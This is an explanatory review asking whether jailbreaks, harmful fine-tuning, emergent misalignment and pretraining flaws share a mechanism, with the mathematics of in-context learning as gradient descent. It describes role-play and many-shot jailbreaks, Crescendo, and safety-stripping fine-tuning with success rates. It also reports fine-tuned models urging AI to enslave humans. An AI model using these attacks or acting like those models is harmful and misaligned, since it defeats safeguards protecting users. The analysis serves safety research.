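# Do Failures in Prompting, Fine-Tuning and Pretraining Share a Common Mechanism?

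## Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting, and how each goes wrong

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions and refuse dangerous requests. A carefully worded prompt can get round these refusals, and a short period of extra training can remove them. Other bad behaviour comes from the text on which the model was first trained. Some researchers argue that all of this is a single process running at different speeds, because a model that picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt seems to do much the same thing as training does. "A single process" could mean the same computation, the same internal estimate or the same broken safeguard. Judging any version of the argument requires knowing how a language model computes and what training changes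 in it.

### Inside a language model

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its context window is the longest stretch of text it can take in at once. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an open Swiss model with a vocabulary of 131,072 text tokens and a context window of 262,144 tokens.

Weights are the numbers that training sets. Activations are the numbers the model computes from its weights and a particular input. A forward pass is one run of this computation, from input tokens to prediction, and it doesn't change the weights.

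The forward pass begins by looking up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then go through a stack of transformer blocks, often dozens of them. Each block has an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write the block as two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

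h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the vectors that enter the block. Each of the two layers computes a result from the current vectors and adds it to them. The running total carried through the model is called the residual stream.

Attention moves information between positions in the text. An attention layer has many heads that work in parallel, and each computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a head updates a position. The head compares that position's query with the key of every position up to and including it. Each comparison gives a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to one. The head then mixes the values in those proportions and writes the mixture into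 the residual stream. In "The dogs in the yard", a head at "yard" can retrieve the information that the subject is plural, which helps the model predict "are" over "is".

The MLP works on each position alone. It multiplies the position's vector by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function σ (in the original transformer, one that sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix:

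MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

According to Barez and colleagues, MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts. MLPs also hold about two-thirds of the weights, by the count in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers. An MLP processes each position separately, so an example early in a prompt can affect a later answer only through attention.

After the last block, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software running the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts the next forward pass.

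### Three ways to change what a model does

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a language model this is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.2 gives a loss of about 1.6, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

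θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the full set of weights, L is the loss on a batch of text, ∇L is its gradient, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Gradient descent repeats this step on one batch after another.

Pretraining starts from random weights and adjusts all of them by gradient descent on a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The first generation of Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and Xu and colleagues then added roughly 2 trillion for the larger model and 4 trillion for the smaller. The result of pretraining is a base model, which continues a news story, a recipe or a quarrel in the style in which it began but is not yet an assistant.

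Fine-tuning takes the same kind of step from the pretrained weights, on a smaller dataset. The result is θ + Δθ, the old weights plus a change that lasts until somebody trains the model again or restores the old weights. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a base model into an assistant. Olmo 3's developers first trained the model to imitate example answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. These stages took 45 billion tokens, less than one percent of the pretraining total, according to the figures in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). For the 32-billion-parameter version, they took about 9 days, after about 47 days of pretraining. Safety training is fine-tuning meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave well. Outsiders can also fine-tune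 a model if they have a copy of the weights or if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which is expensive in a large model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. LoRA freezes each pretrained matrix W₀ and trains only an addition to it, the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank of the change, roughly the number of independent directions in which it can move the layer's output. A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, as in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while a rank-one change to it takes fewer than 25,000. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough. Using a rank of four in only some of the attention matrices reduced the file that stores GPT-3's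 fine-tuning from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Because BA is added to W₀, an operator can merge it into the weights permanently or subtract it again.

In-context learning changes no weights. A prompt might list "sea: mer", "house: maison" and "dog: chien", and then "bread:". A capable model continues with "pain" without being told to translate into French. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) count in-context learning among the most striking features of language models and consider its mechanism still largely unknown. Attention draws on the examples in the context window, which changes the activations at the end of the prompt. The effect lasts only while the examples remain in the window. A handful of examples, which researchers call shots, can be enough, and the size of the window sets the upper limit. During 2023, that size grew from about 4,000 tokens to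 as many as 10 million (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, 2024).

### Five kinds of failure

Suppose a restaurant chain has trained its assistant never to give out the chain's sauce recipe, which can stand in for dangerous information.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to do what its training taught it to refuse. The simplest kind relies on wording or framing alone and contains no examples of the forbidden behaviour. For instance, a model trained to withhold a recipe refuses a customer who asks for it outright, but provides it when asked for a short play in which a chef dictates it to an apprentice. Other prompts of this kind give the model two conflicting instructions, so that it can hardly follow one of them and still refuse.

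Many-shot jailbreaking does demonstrate it. The customer pastes in a hundred invented exchanges in which an assistant hands over other restaurants' recipes, then asks for the sauce recipe. Anil and colleagues tested the method with harmful requests on Claude 2.0, a 2023 Anthropic model. Five examples had no effect, 256 worked consistently, and the effect grew predictably with the number of examples. They also asked five models from four companies yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, and about 128 examples were enough to make every model give the bad answers.

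Harmful fine-tuning is fine-tuning that weakens or removes a model's safety training, whether or not anyone meant it to. For example, somebody trains the restaurant's assistant on a few exchanges in which it gives recipes away, and from then on it gives them to anyone who asks, even when the prompt is ordinary. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect with 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of answers with the worst grade. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples raised its rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than 20 cents. The rate for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after five gradient steps on ten examples, and to 80.3% with fifty examples.

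The training data need not look harmful. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers, and the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. The damage was smaller than with harmful examples, but nobody would have screened out the data. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites later work in which as few as 100 benign examples severely degraded safety. In another of the 2023 experiments, the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten conversations that contained nothing toxic but gave it a new identity as a wholly obedient agent, and its rate rose from 0% to 87.3%. The system prompt announcing this identity was not enough by itself, since the 0% was measured with that prompt already in place.

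Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives a mild example of such data, in which an assistant asked about gear for whitewater kayaking answers that a helmet and life jacket are not strictly necessary. Models trained on careless sports advice like this also give malicious answers to questions unrelated to sport. In the best-known experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 6,000 coding tasks, each with a solution that contained an undisclosed security flaw. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including some that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

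This differs from the effect of harmful fine-tuning. The models trained on insecure code still refused most openly harmful requests, whereas models that Betley and colleagues had trained to comply with such requests did comply but showed no comparable misalignment elsewhere. Emergent misalignment can also stay hidden. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which involved fish and contained poison. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

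Models inherit some bad behaviour from pretraining text, without any attacker or fine-tuning. People write a great deal that is false or unkind, and a base model learns to predict what people write. If asked what happens to swallowed chewing gum, it may repeat the common myth that the gum stays in the stomach for seven years. The TruthfulQA test measures how much models mimic such falsehoods. These problems arise because models are trained to predict the next token, which, as Qi and colleagues point out, is a different aim from being helpful, truthful and harmless. The article *Desired behaviors* describes this mismatch as the technical problem that the field of alignment set out to solve, and safety training is part of the attempt to correct it.

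### The same examples in two places

Safety training uses thousands or millions of data points. Qi and colleagues largely undid it by fine-tuning on a hundred examples or fewer, and Anil and colleagues got past it with a few hundred examples in a prompt. Both studies used example conversations in which a user makes a request the model should refuse and the assistant complies. Both included a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo but scored it on different tests, so we can't tell from their counts which method needs fewer examples.

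In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define one set of N harmful question-answer pairs and use it both as the contents of a prompt and as the dataset for a hypothetical round of fine-tuning. Either way, a model that used to refuse a request begins to answer it, although the prompt doesn't change any of the model's weights.

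## What it would mean for the failures to share a mechanism

Chen and colleagues use the same dataset for prompting and fine-tuning, and they draw a strong conclusion from this. They argue that a model that has just read N harmful question-answer pairs is in a state structurally equivalent to that of a model fine-tuned on them. The argument has four steps once pretraining is included.

1. In-context learning approximates gradient descent on the examples in the prompt.
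2. Harmful examples in a prompt therefore act like harmful fine-tuning.
3. Fine-tuning and pretraining are both gradient descent.
4. So the failures that come from prompts, fine-tuning and pretraining are one process at different timescales.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim about trained models. A mathematical proof can establish that a transformer is able to imitate a gradient step, but it takes experiments to find out whether a particular language model does so. Premise 2 is also empirical, and it is a stronger claim. The imitation would have to hold for refusals as well as for translating words, and reduce the same loss that fine-tuning reduces. The direct check is to fine-tune a copy of the model on the pairs in the prompt and compare it with the prompted original.

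One finding already challenges the word "harmful" in premise 2. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that long stretches of harmless or meaningless text weakened refusals about as much as harmful examples did, in prompts that also contained a malicious instruction. Meaningless text can't teach a model to comply by example. But fine-tuning on the ordinary Alpaca data also weakened refusals, so this finding doesn't show a difference between prompts and training.

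Premise 3 is true of the procedure, but safety training uses the same procedure. Gradient descent taught the restaurant's assistant to withhold the sauce recipe, and a few more steps on other data taught it to hand the recipe over. The procedure therefore doesn't explain why a model has one behaviour and not the other, which depends on the data, the loss and the starting weights. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that the starting weights matter. The activations that test questions produced in models before narrow fine-tuning predicted how well aligned the answers would be afterwards.

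### Marr's three levels

"Process" and "mechanism" can refer to several things, and a framework from cognitive science helps to separate them. In 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed studying information-processing systems at three levels, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses to solve it. The implementation level covers their physical form, which for a language model means its weights and artificial neurons.

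Marr used the example of a cash register. At the computational level it does arithmetic, so the total can't depend on the order in which the cashier enters the items. An old register does this with decimal gearwheels, and a modern one does it in binary on a chip. The registers agree at the computational level and differ at the other two levels. Systems can also share hardware but differ at the computational level, since the chip in the modern register could run a chess program instead.

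An explanation can succeed at one level without settling the others. Ku and colleagues describe a prediction that follows from the training objective alone: a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text. When asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29, which appears less often in writing. The prediction held, and making it required no knowledge of how GPT-4 counts. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) warns against assuming that something inside a system applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, just because the system's behaviour fits it.

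Marr's levels can also describe either the training algorithm or the trained model. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that earlier work on machine learning put the training algorithm at the algorithmic level, whereas newer methods let researchers look for algorithms inside the trained model. Premise 3 is about the training algorithm, while a jailbreak takes place inside a trained model.

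### Three claims under one name

"Same update rule" means that a prompt changes behaviour through the same computation as a training step. This is a claim about the algorithmic level, and it is the claim made in premises 1 and 2.

"Same hidden variable" is the claim that prompts and training both shift the same internal estimate of which task or persona applies. They may shift it in different ways, just as a diuretic lowers blood pressure by removing fluid and a vasodilator lowers it by widening the vessels. The claim is partly computational, since it describes what the model infers, and partly algorithmic, since the model must represent the estimate somewhere. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) makes a version of this claim testable. In the paper's account, examples in a prompt add evidence for a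 persona, while steering (adding a chosen vector to the activations) changes the persona's prior probability. The two effects add in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two hypotheses. Extending this account from steering to fine-tuning is a further step.

"Same weak point" is the claim that prompts and training defeat the same thin safeguard, possibly by different means. It is closest to the implementation level because it concerns a particular part of a particular network, and it is compatible with any number of algorithms.

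The three claims lead to different expectations in four kinds of experiment.

| Experiment | Same update rule | Same hidden variable | Same weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add examples one at a time | Each has the effect of one more training example | Each adds evidence, and training shifts the starting point | The two curves may have different shapes |
| Exchange prompt examples for training steps | They replace each other at a predictable rate | Their effects add on the log-odds scale | Either can finish what the other began, at no fixed rate |
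| Block both with one intervention | The same refusals, added to the prompt or the dataset, offset both equally | Holding the estimate steady stops both | Repairing the safeguard stops both |
| Ask new kinds of question | The same pattern appears, mistakes included | The same pattern appears wherever the task or persona matters | The patterns agree only where the safeguard applied |

The update-rule claim would be refuted if prompting and training used the same examples and reached the same accuracy but still consistently generalised differently. The hidden-variable claim would fail if holding the estimate steady stopped the misbehaviour caused by training but not by prompts, or the reverse. The weak-point claim would fail if repairing the safeguard worked against only one of these two kinds of misbehaviour. A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the researchers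 may have targeted the wrong part of the network.

### How much each experiment can show

Similar curves are weak evidence. As *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) points out, accounts based on gradient descent and accounts based on Bayesian inference both predict that a model adapts gradually to its context. The simplest case shows where they part. Let z be the log-odds that a model complies, let p be the corresponding probability, and suppose that z is the only number that can change. After one example of compliance, the two rules give:

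gradient step: z′ = z + η(1 − p)

Bayesian update: z′ = z + ℓ

Here η is the step size, and ℓ is the log of how many times more probable the example is if the model is in a compliant role than if it is not. The gradient step shrinks as the error shrinks, from 0.9η when p is 0.1 to 0.1η when p is 0.9. The Bayesian step stays the same if the examples are independent. This contrast is less clear in real prompts, since Bigelow and colleagues could fit their curves only by letting evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples.

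Matching accuracy can also hide different strategies. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama3-8B pairs of whole numbers with meaningless labels, either in a prompt or as training data, in the same order. Accuracy on new pairs rose at a similar speed both ways. But with the examples in the prompt, the model tended more strongly to label pairs by which number was larger, even when that was not the rule.

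A stricter test is whether one method can substitute for another. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports such a substitution for ordinary tasks, such as giving a word's antonym. Models with edited weights and no examples did as well as the unedited model with about eight examples. But adding a single example to the prompt lowered every edited model's score by 5 to 18 points, and the scores recovered only with more examples. The edits contained a detector fitted to prompts without examples, and the added text moved the activations away from what it detected. Edits designed for prompts with a known number of examples did better than the examples alone. So the edits and examples failed to add up because of how the edits were made, which doesn't refute a shared variable. But the result does show that one successful substitution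 isn't enough to prove there is one.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) offers a useful design for studying interventions. It measures how a set of demonstrations changes the activations at the end of a query, then averages this change over 40 queries to get the shared component. It tests the demonstrations with only that component and with everything except it, and does the same for a LoRA, using a random vector of equal size as a control. If the shared component produces most of the effect in both cases, both work through a general shift rather than through separate answers to separate queries. The stronger hidden-variable claim requires that removing the component found in the demonstrations also undoes the LoRA's effect.

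The generalisation test compares how well a model generalises from the same information when it is given in the prompt and when it is learned through fine-tuning. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) ran this comparison on datasets of new information, isolated from what the models knew from pretraining. In some cases, the models generalised better from the prompt. This is evidence against the simplest form of the update-rule claim, though a looser approximation remains possible.

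### Jailbreaks without examples

The customer's request for a play about a chef contains no question paired with a compliant answer, so the model has no dataset on which it could be performing implicit fine-tuning. Premise 2 therefore does not apply, and the unifying argument does not cover one of the most familiar kinds of jailbreak.

The usual explanation for jailbreaks is instead the model's earlier training. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes. Competing objectives arise when a prompt sets safety against other things the model was trained to do, such as following instructions. Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse. Neither cause requires the model to learn anything while reading the prompt. In support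 of their proposal, Wei and colleagues used it to design jailbreaks that worked on the leading models of the time. However, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the reasons for such failures insufficiently understood.

A defender of the argument could count every prompt as a weight change, but premise 1 would then cover a shopping list as well as the play about the chef, and it would no longer predict which prompts will be harmful. Dherin and colleagues derived an implicit weight update that exists for any prompt, with or without examples. The same derivation holds for a network with random, untrained weights, which has learned nothing that a jailbreak could exploit. Dherin and colleagues also point out that any sequence of weight changes can be written as gradient descent on a loss chosen to fit it.

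Instructions and examples also seem to work differently. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, gave models the same tasks in both forms, for instance by listing countries with their capitals or by asking for the capital. They ranked attention heads by how much each helped produce the right answer. The top 20 heads for examples and the top 20 for instructions had only 4 in common in the Llama-3.1-8B models and 7 in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B models. These tasks were harmless, and a role-play jailbreak may differ from a plain instruction. But if two prompts for the same task rely on mostly different parts of a model, the claim that prompting and training share an algorithm needs its own evidence.

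The hidden-variable claim fits role-play better. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed three models to play 275 characters and compared the resulting activations with those of the default assistant. The difference gave a direction along which a model moves as it leaves the assistant role. Keeping activations within a normal range along this direction made persona-based jailbreaks succeed less often. The direction also appeared in pretrained models that had not yet been trained as assistants. So describing a character, without giving examples of its behaviour, can move an internal quantity that matters for safety and seems to date from pretraining.

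Fine-tuning can change how often such a prompt succeeds. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), prompts that matched a bad character succeeded at most 1% of the time on two ordinary models. On copies fine-tuned to show that character, the same prompts succeeded 45% to 81% of the time. This would be expected if training had already made the character more probable and the prompt then raised its probability enough for it to appear. The experiment alone doesn't establish that, and Su and colleagues describe their evidence from inside the models as correlational.

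Reworded requests are harder to explain by a persona, because a model that fails to recognise a dangerous request in an unusual form may still be acting as a helpful assistant. The weak-point claim could cover both cases if every jailbreak ultimately broke the same safeguard, but the available evidence is mixed. *TERM* (2026) mapped activations from a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found different families of jailbreak spread over several regions, overlapping with harmless prompts. Such maps reduce thousands of dimensions to two or three, so they can miss a feature the jailbreaks share.

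*Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) looked instead at the start of the reply, comparing the 100 most likely opening tokens before and after each request was transformed. In Gemma 4, 75.6% of the risky opening tokens were not among the original 100. In Qwen 3.8, 56.7% were already among them but became risky only in the new context. The models therefore reach bad answers in different ways, though both ways involve the first words of the reply.

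Chen and colleagues designed a defence against many-shot jailbreaking that adds one example of a refusal after the user's request. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it also cut the success rate of Crescendo, an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation, from 77% to zero on one set of harmful requests. This gives some support to the idea that the two attacks exploit a common weak point. Crescendo uses no prepared demonstrations, but the model's earlier answers remain in the context window, and each concession may serve as an example for the next.

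## How a forward pass can match a step of gradient descent

Most of the mathematics behind premise 1 comes from linear regression, a problem much simpler than language. Linear regression means finding a formula that predicts a label by multiplying each input number by a weight and adding up the results. Researchers train small transformers only on prompts that list some inputs with their labels and end with a new input, whose label the model has to predict. They know the true rule behind every prompt, so they can compare a model's answers with those of any textbook algorithm.

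### One attention layer, one gradient step

Take the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new input 3. The rule is to double the input, so the right answer is 6. The formula to fit is y = wx, with a single weight w that starts at 0. The loss is half the summed squared error:

L(w) = ½(1w − 2)² + ½(2w − 4)²

Its gradient at w = 0 is (−2 × 1) + (−4 × 2) = −10. A gradient step of size 0.1 therefore moves the weight from 0 to 1, and the prediction for the input 3 rises from 0 to 3, which is halfway to the right answer.

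The same prediction can come from a calculation that leaves the weight alone. Let eᵢ = yᵢ − wxᵢ be the error on example i, and let x be the new input. Then:

(w + η Σ eᵢxᵢ) x = wx + η Σ eᵢ(xᵢx)

The left side changes the weight and applies it to the new input. The right side keeps the old weight, multiplies the new input by each example's input, uses the product to scale that example's error, and adds the total to the old prediction. An attention head without softmax does the same if its query is the new input, its keys are the example inputs and its values are the errors. In the example, the products, which are the attention scores, are 3 and 6, and the errors are 2 and 4. The head computes (3 × 2) + (6 × 4) = 30, and multiplying by 0.1 gives 3, as before.

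Attention without softmax is known as linear attention. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote down weight matrices that make one linear attention layer perform this calculation. Each token holds an example's input and label side by side. The query and key matrices pick out the input, the value matrix computes the error, and an output matrix supplies the step size. (Their loss averages over the examples instead of summing, so the step size here would have to be 0.2.)

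In standard attention, softmax turns the scores 3 and 6 into the fractions 0.05 and 0.95. A head with the same keys and values then gives a different answer, 3.9, which is a weighted average of the two labels. This average can't exceed the largest label in the prompt unless a later matrix scales it up.

Layers of this kind can also be stacked. The layer updates the examples along with the new input, subtracting from each label the part that the improved weight accounts for, so the labels 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. A second layer works on these remainders and adds 0.1 × ((3 × 1) + (6 × 2)) = 1.5, which raises the prediction to 4.5, the same result as a second gradient step. Each layer changes the data without changing the weights.

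### What training finds

The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training might find others. To check, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks, never repeating a task. Each task had ten examples, each consisting of ten numbers and a label. They compared the trained layer with one gradient step, using the step size that worked best across tasks. On 10,000 new tasks, the two made almost identical predictions, and those predictions responded almost identically to small changes in the new input.

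They also compared the weights. The layer's output doesn't change if one of its matrices is multiplied by a constant and another is divided by it. After correcting for this, the trained weights matched the construction, and a layer built from the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either. On inputs larger than those in training, the trained layer and the gradient step lost accuracy in the same way. The update-rule claim predicts this kind of agreement, including in the errors.

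The match gets looser as the models become more realistic. Transformers with several linear attention layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs between steps to reduce the influence of the directions in which the inputs vary most. Matching a five-layer model required tuning ten additional numbers, and averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer preserved the loss. With softmax and the usual rescaling steps restored, the models still resembled gradient descent, but less closely.

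Ordinary text doesn't pack a question and its answer into one token. When inputs and labels arrived as separate tokens, a two-layer model matched only one gradient step. Its first layer seemed to copy each label to the position of its input, leaving only the second layer for the step. Training succeeded only when the first layer used softmax. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain a limited part of in-context learning, and noted that they had studied only small transformers and simple regression problems.

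### Faster algorithms than gradient descent

Plain gradient descent struggles when inputs vary much more in one direction than in another. Suppose the variance is 100 along one direction and 1 along the other. The step size has to be small enough not to overshoot in the first direction, and this makes progress in the second about a hundred times slower. Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix D, which can give each direction a step size of its own:

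w′ = w − D ∇L(w)

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that the best possible weights for a single linear attention layer carry out one such step. The proof assumes regression tasks with normally distributed inputs and true weights. If the prompt has n examples and the variance along direction i is λᵢ, then the step size for that direction is:

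dᵢ = 1 / ( λᵢ(n + 1)/n + (Σλₖ)/n )

With very many examples, this approaches 1/λᵢ, so the two step sizes in the example approach 0.01 and 1. With ten examples, they are about 0.008 and 0.09, so the layer takes a much smaller step along the second direction when it has little data. The layer learned these step sizes from its training tasks, so they are in the weights before the prompt arrives. Ahn and colleagues note that Zhang, Frei and Bartlett separately proved that training by gradient descent reaches this optimum. The results for deeper models are weaker. Ahn and colleagues showed that certain weights at which the training gradient is zero perform one preconditioned step per layer, but did not show that these weights are optimal.

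A stronger challenge to the gradient-descent account comes from Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. Gradient descent is a first-order method, since it uses only the slope of the loss. Second-order methods also use the curvature, which is the rate at which the slope changes. Iterative Newton, the method in their main comparison, repeatedly improves an estimate M of the inverse of the curvature S:

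M′ = 2M − MSM

For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), S is 1² + 2² = 5, and the fitted weight is M × ((1 × 2) + (2 × 4)) = 10M. Starting from a weight of 1, both methods approach the true weight of 2 as follows.

| Steps taken | Gradient descent, step size 0.1 | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.992 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at every step, while iterative Newton squares the fraction of the error that remains, taking it from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and then 1/256.

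Fu and colleagues trained 12-layer GPT-2-style transformers, with softmax attention and MLPs, on prompts of up to 40 examples with 20 numbers each. They then fitted a separate output layer at every depth to get a prediction after each layer. Between the third and ninth layers, each layer improved the prediction by about as much as three Newton iterations. Some single layers improved it as much as hundreds of gradient steps.

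Fu and colleagues repeated the test with variances of 100 and 1, and drew new directions for every prompt so that no fixed preconditioner could help. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, while the 12-layer transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations. They don't claim that the transformer runs Iterative Newton specifically, because BFGS, which also estimates curvature, fitted about as well. They also constructed a transformer that performs k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers. That construction needs a full layer for each iteration, but each trained layer matches about three iterations, so the trained layers must be using a different method.

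Part of this dispute is about what to call gradient descent. Fu and colleagues mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent reached second-order speed. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) still describes the regression methods found in transformers as basically gradient descent, with one partial exception. It also cites a result that linear attention can approximate the formula that solves a simple regression task without repeated steps. The speed matters for premise 1 whatever the method is called. Fine-tuning takes first-order steps, so if a forward pass gets far more out of the same examples, there is no reason to expect a prompt of a hundred examples to have the same effect as fine-tuning on those examples.

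The results so far mostly concern linear attention or the prediction of numbers, whereas language models use softmax and choose among tokens. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, studied a single softmax attention layer that had to classify points. Each prompt gave 100 labelled points on a sphere, 20 from each of five classes, followed by a point without a label. The layer's score for class c is, up to a constant:

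score(c) = Σ over examples of class c of exp(xᵢ·x/σ²) / Σ over all examples of exp(xᵢ·x/σ²)

Here xᵢ·x measures how similar example i is to the new point, and σ controls how quickly an example's influence falls off with distance. Dragutinović and colleagues showed that this formula equals one step of kernel gradient descent, which is gradient descent on a model that compares inputs only through such a similarity measure. Dividing by the total acts as a step size that changes with the prompt and shrinks when many examples lie close to the new point.

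Most trained softmax layers matched this formula, but a minority instead attended to the most distant examples and ruled out their labels. The formula can also be read without gradients, as a count of labels that gives nearby examples more weight. The derivation also assumes that the step starts from weights of zero, meaning no prior knowledge of the classes, which isn't true of a model that safety training has taught to refuse.

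A transformer and a classical algorithm can agree closely on ordinary prompts and still work differently. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites research on linear regression in which inputs designed to mislead one transformer often failed to mislead a classical algorithm, or even another transformer trained from a different random start. If they all ran the same algorithm in the same way, inputs that misled one should also mislead the others.

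### A prompt as a change to the weights

Dherin and colleagues asked whether some change to the MLP's weights could replace the prompt and leave the output exactly the same. Their approach doesn't depend on regression.

Let x be the query, the last token of the input, and let C be the context that comes before it. A(x) is the output of the attention layer at the query when the model sees the query alone, and A(C, x) is the output when the context is there too. The difference between them, δ = A(C, x) − A(x), is everything the context contributes at this point. The MLP then multiplies what it receives by its first weight matrix, W. A change ΔW can stand in for the context if:

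(W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(C, x)

Subtracting W A(x) from both sides leaves ΔW A(x) = Wδ. The following matrix satisfies this:

ΔW = (Wδ) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

The numerator is a column times a row, so it is a matrix of rank one, the lowest rank that LoRA allows. Multiplying the row by A(x) gives ‖A(x)‖², the squared length of the vector, which cancels the denominator and leaves Wδ. The rest of the MLP then performs the same calculation as it would with the context present, so its output is the same.

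A two-dimensional example shows how little is involved. Let W be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, and let A(x) = (1, 0) and A(C, x) = (1, 1). Then δ = (0, 1), and, with semicolons separating the rows:

ΔW = [0 0; 1 0]

W + ΔW = [1 0; 1 1]

The new matrix turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), so the model without the context now passes on the same vector as it would with the context. Other choices of ΔW would also work, because the second entry of A(x) is zero and the second column of ΔW could therefore hold any numbers. Dherin and colleagues proved that their formula gives the smallest change that works, measured by the sum of its squared entries. This change also has no effect on vectors at right angles to A(x), such as (0, 1).

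A real transformer block needs one more correction because the residual stream also carries the attention layer's output past the MLP. δ therefore has to be added after the MLP too, for instance through b₂, the last term in the MLP formula. In a ten-layer transformer with both corrections in every block, the intermediate outputs with and without the context differed by about a millionth. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every position in the text, each with its own rank-one update, and to the placement of rescaling steps that is common in practice.

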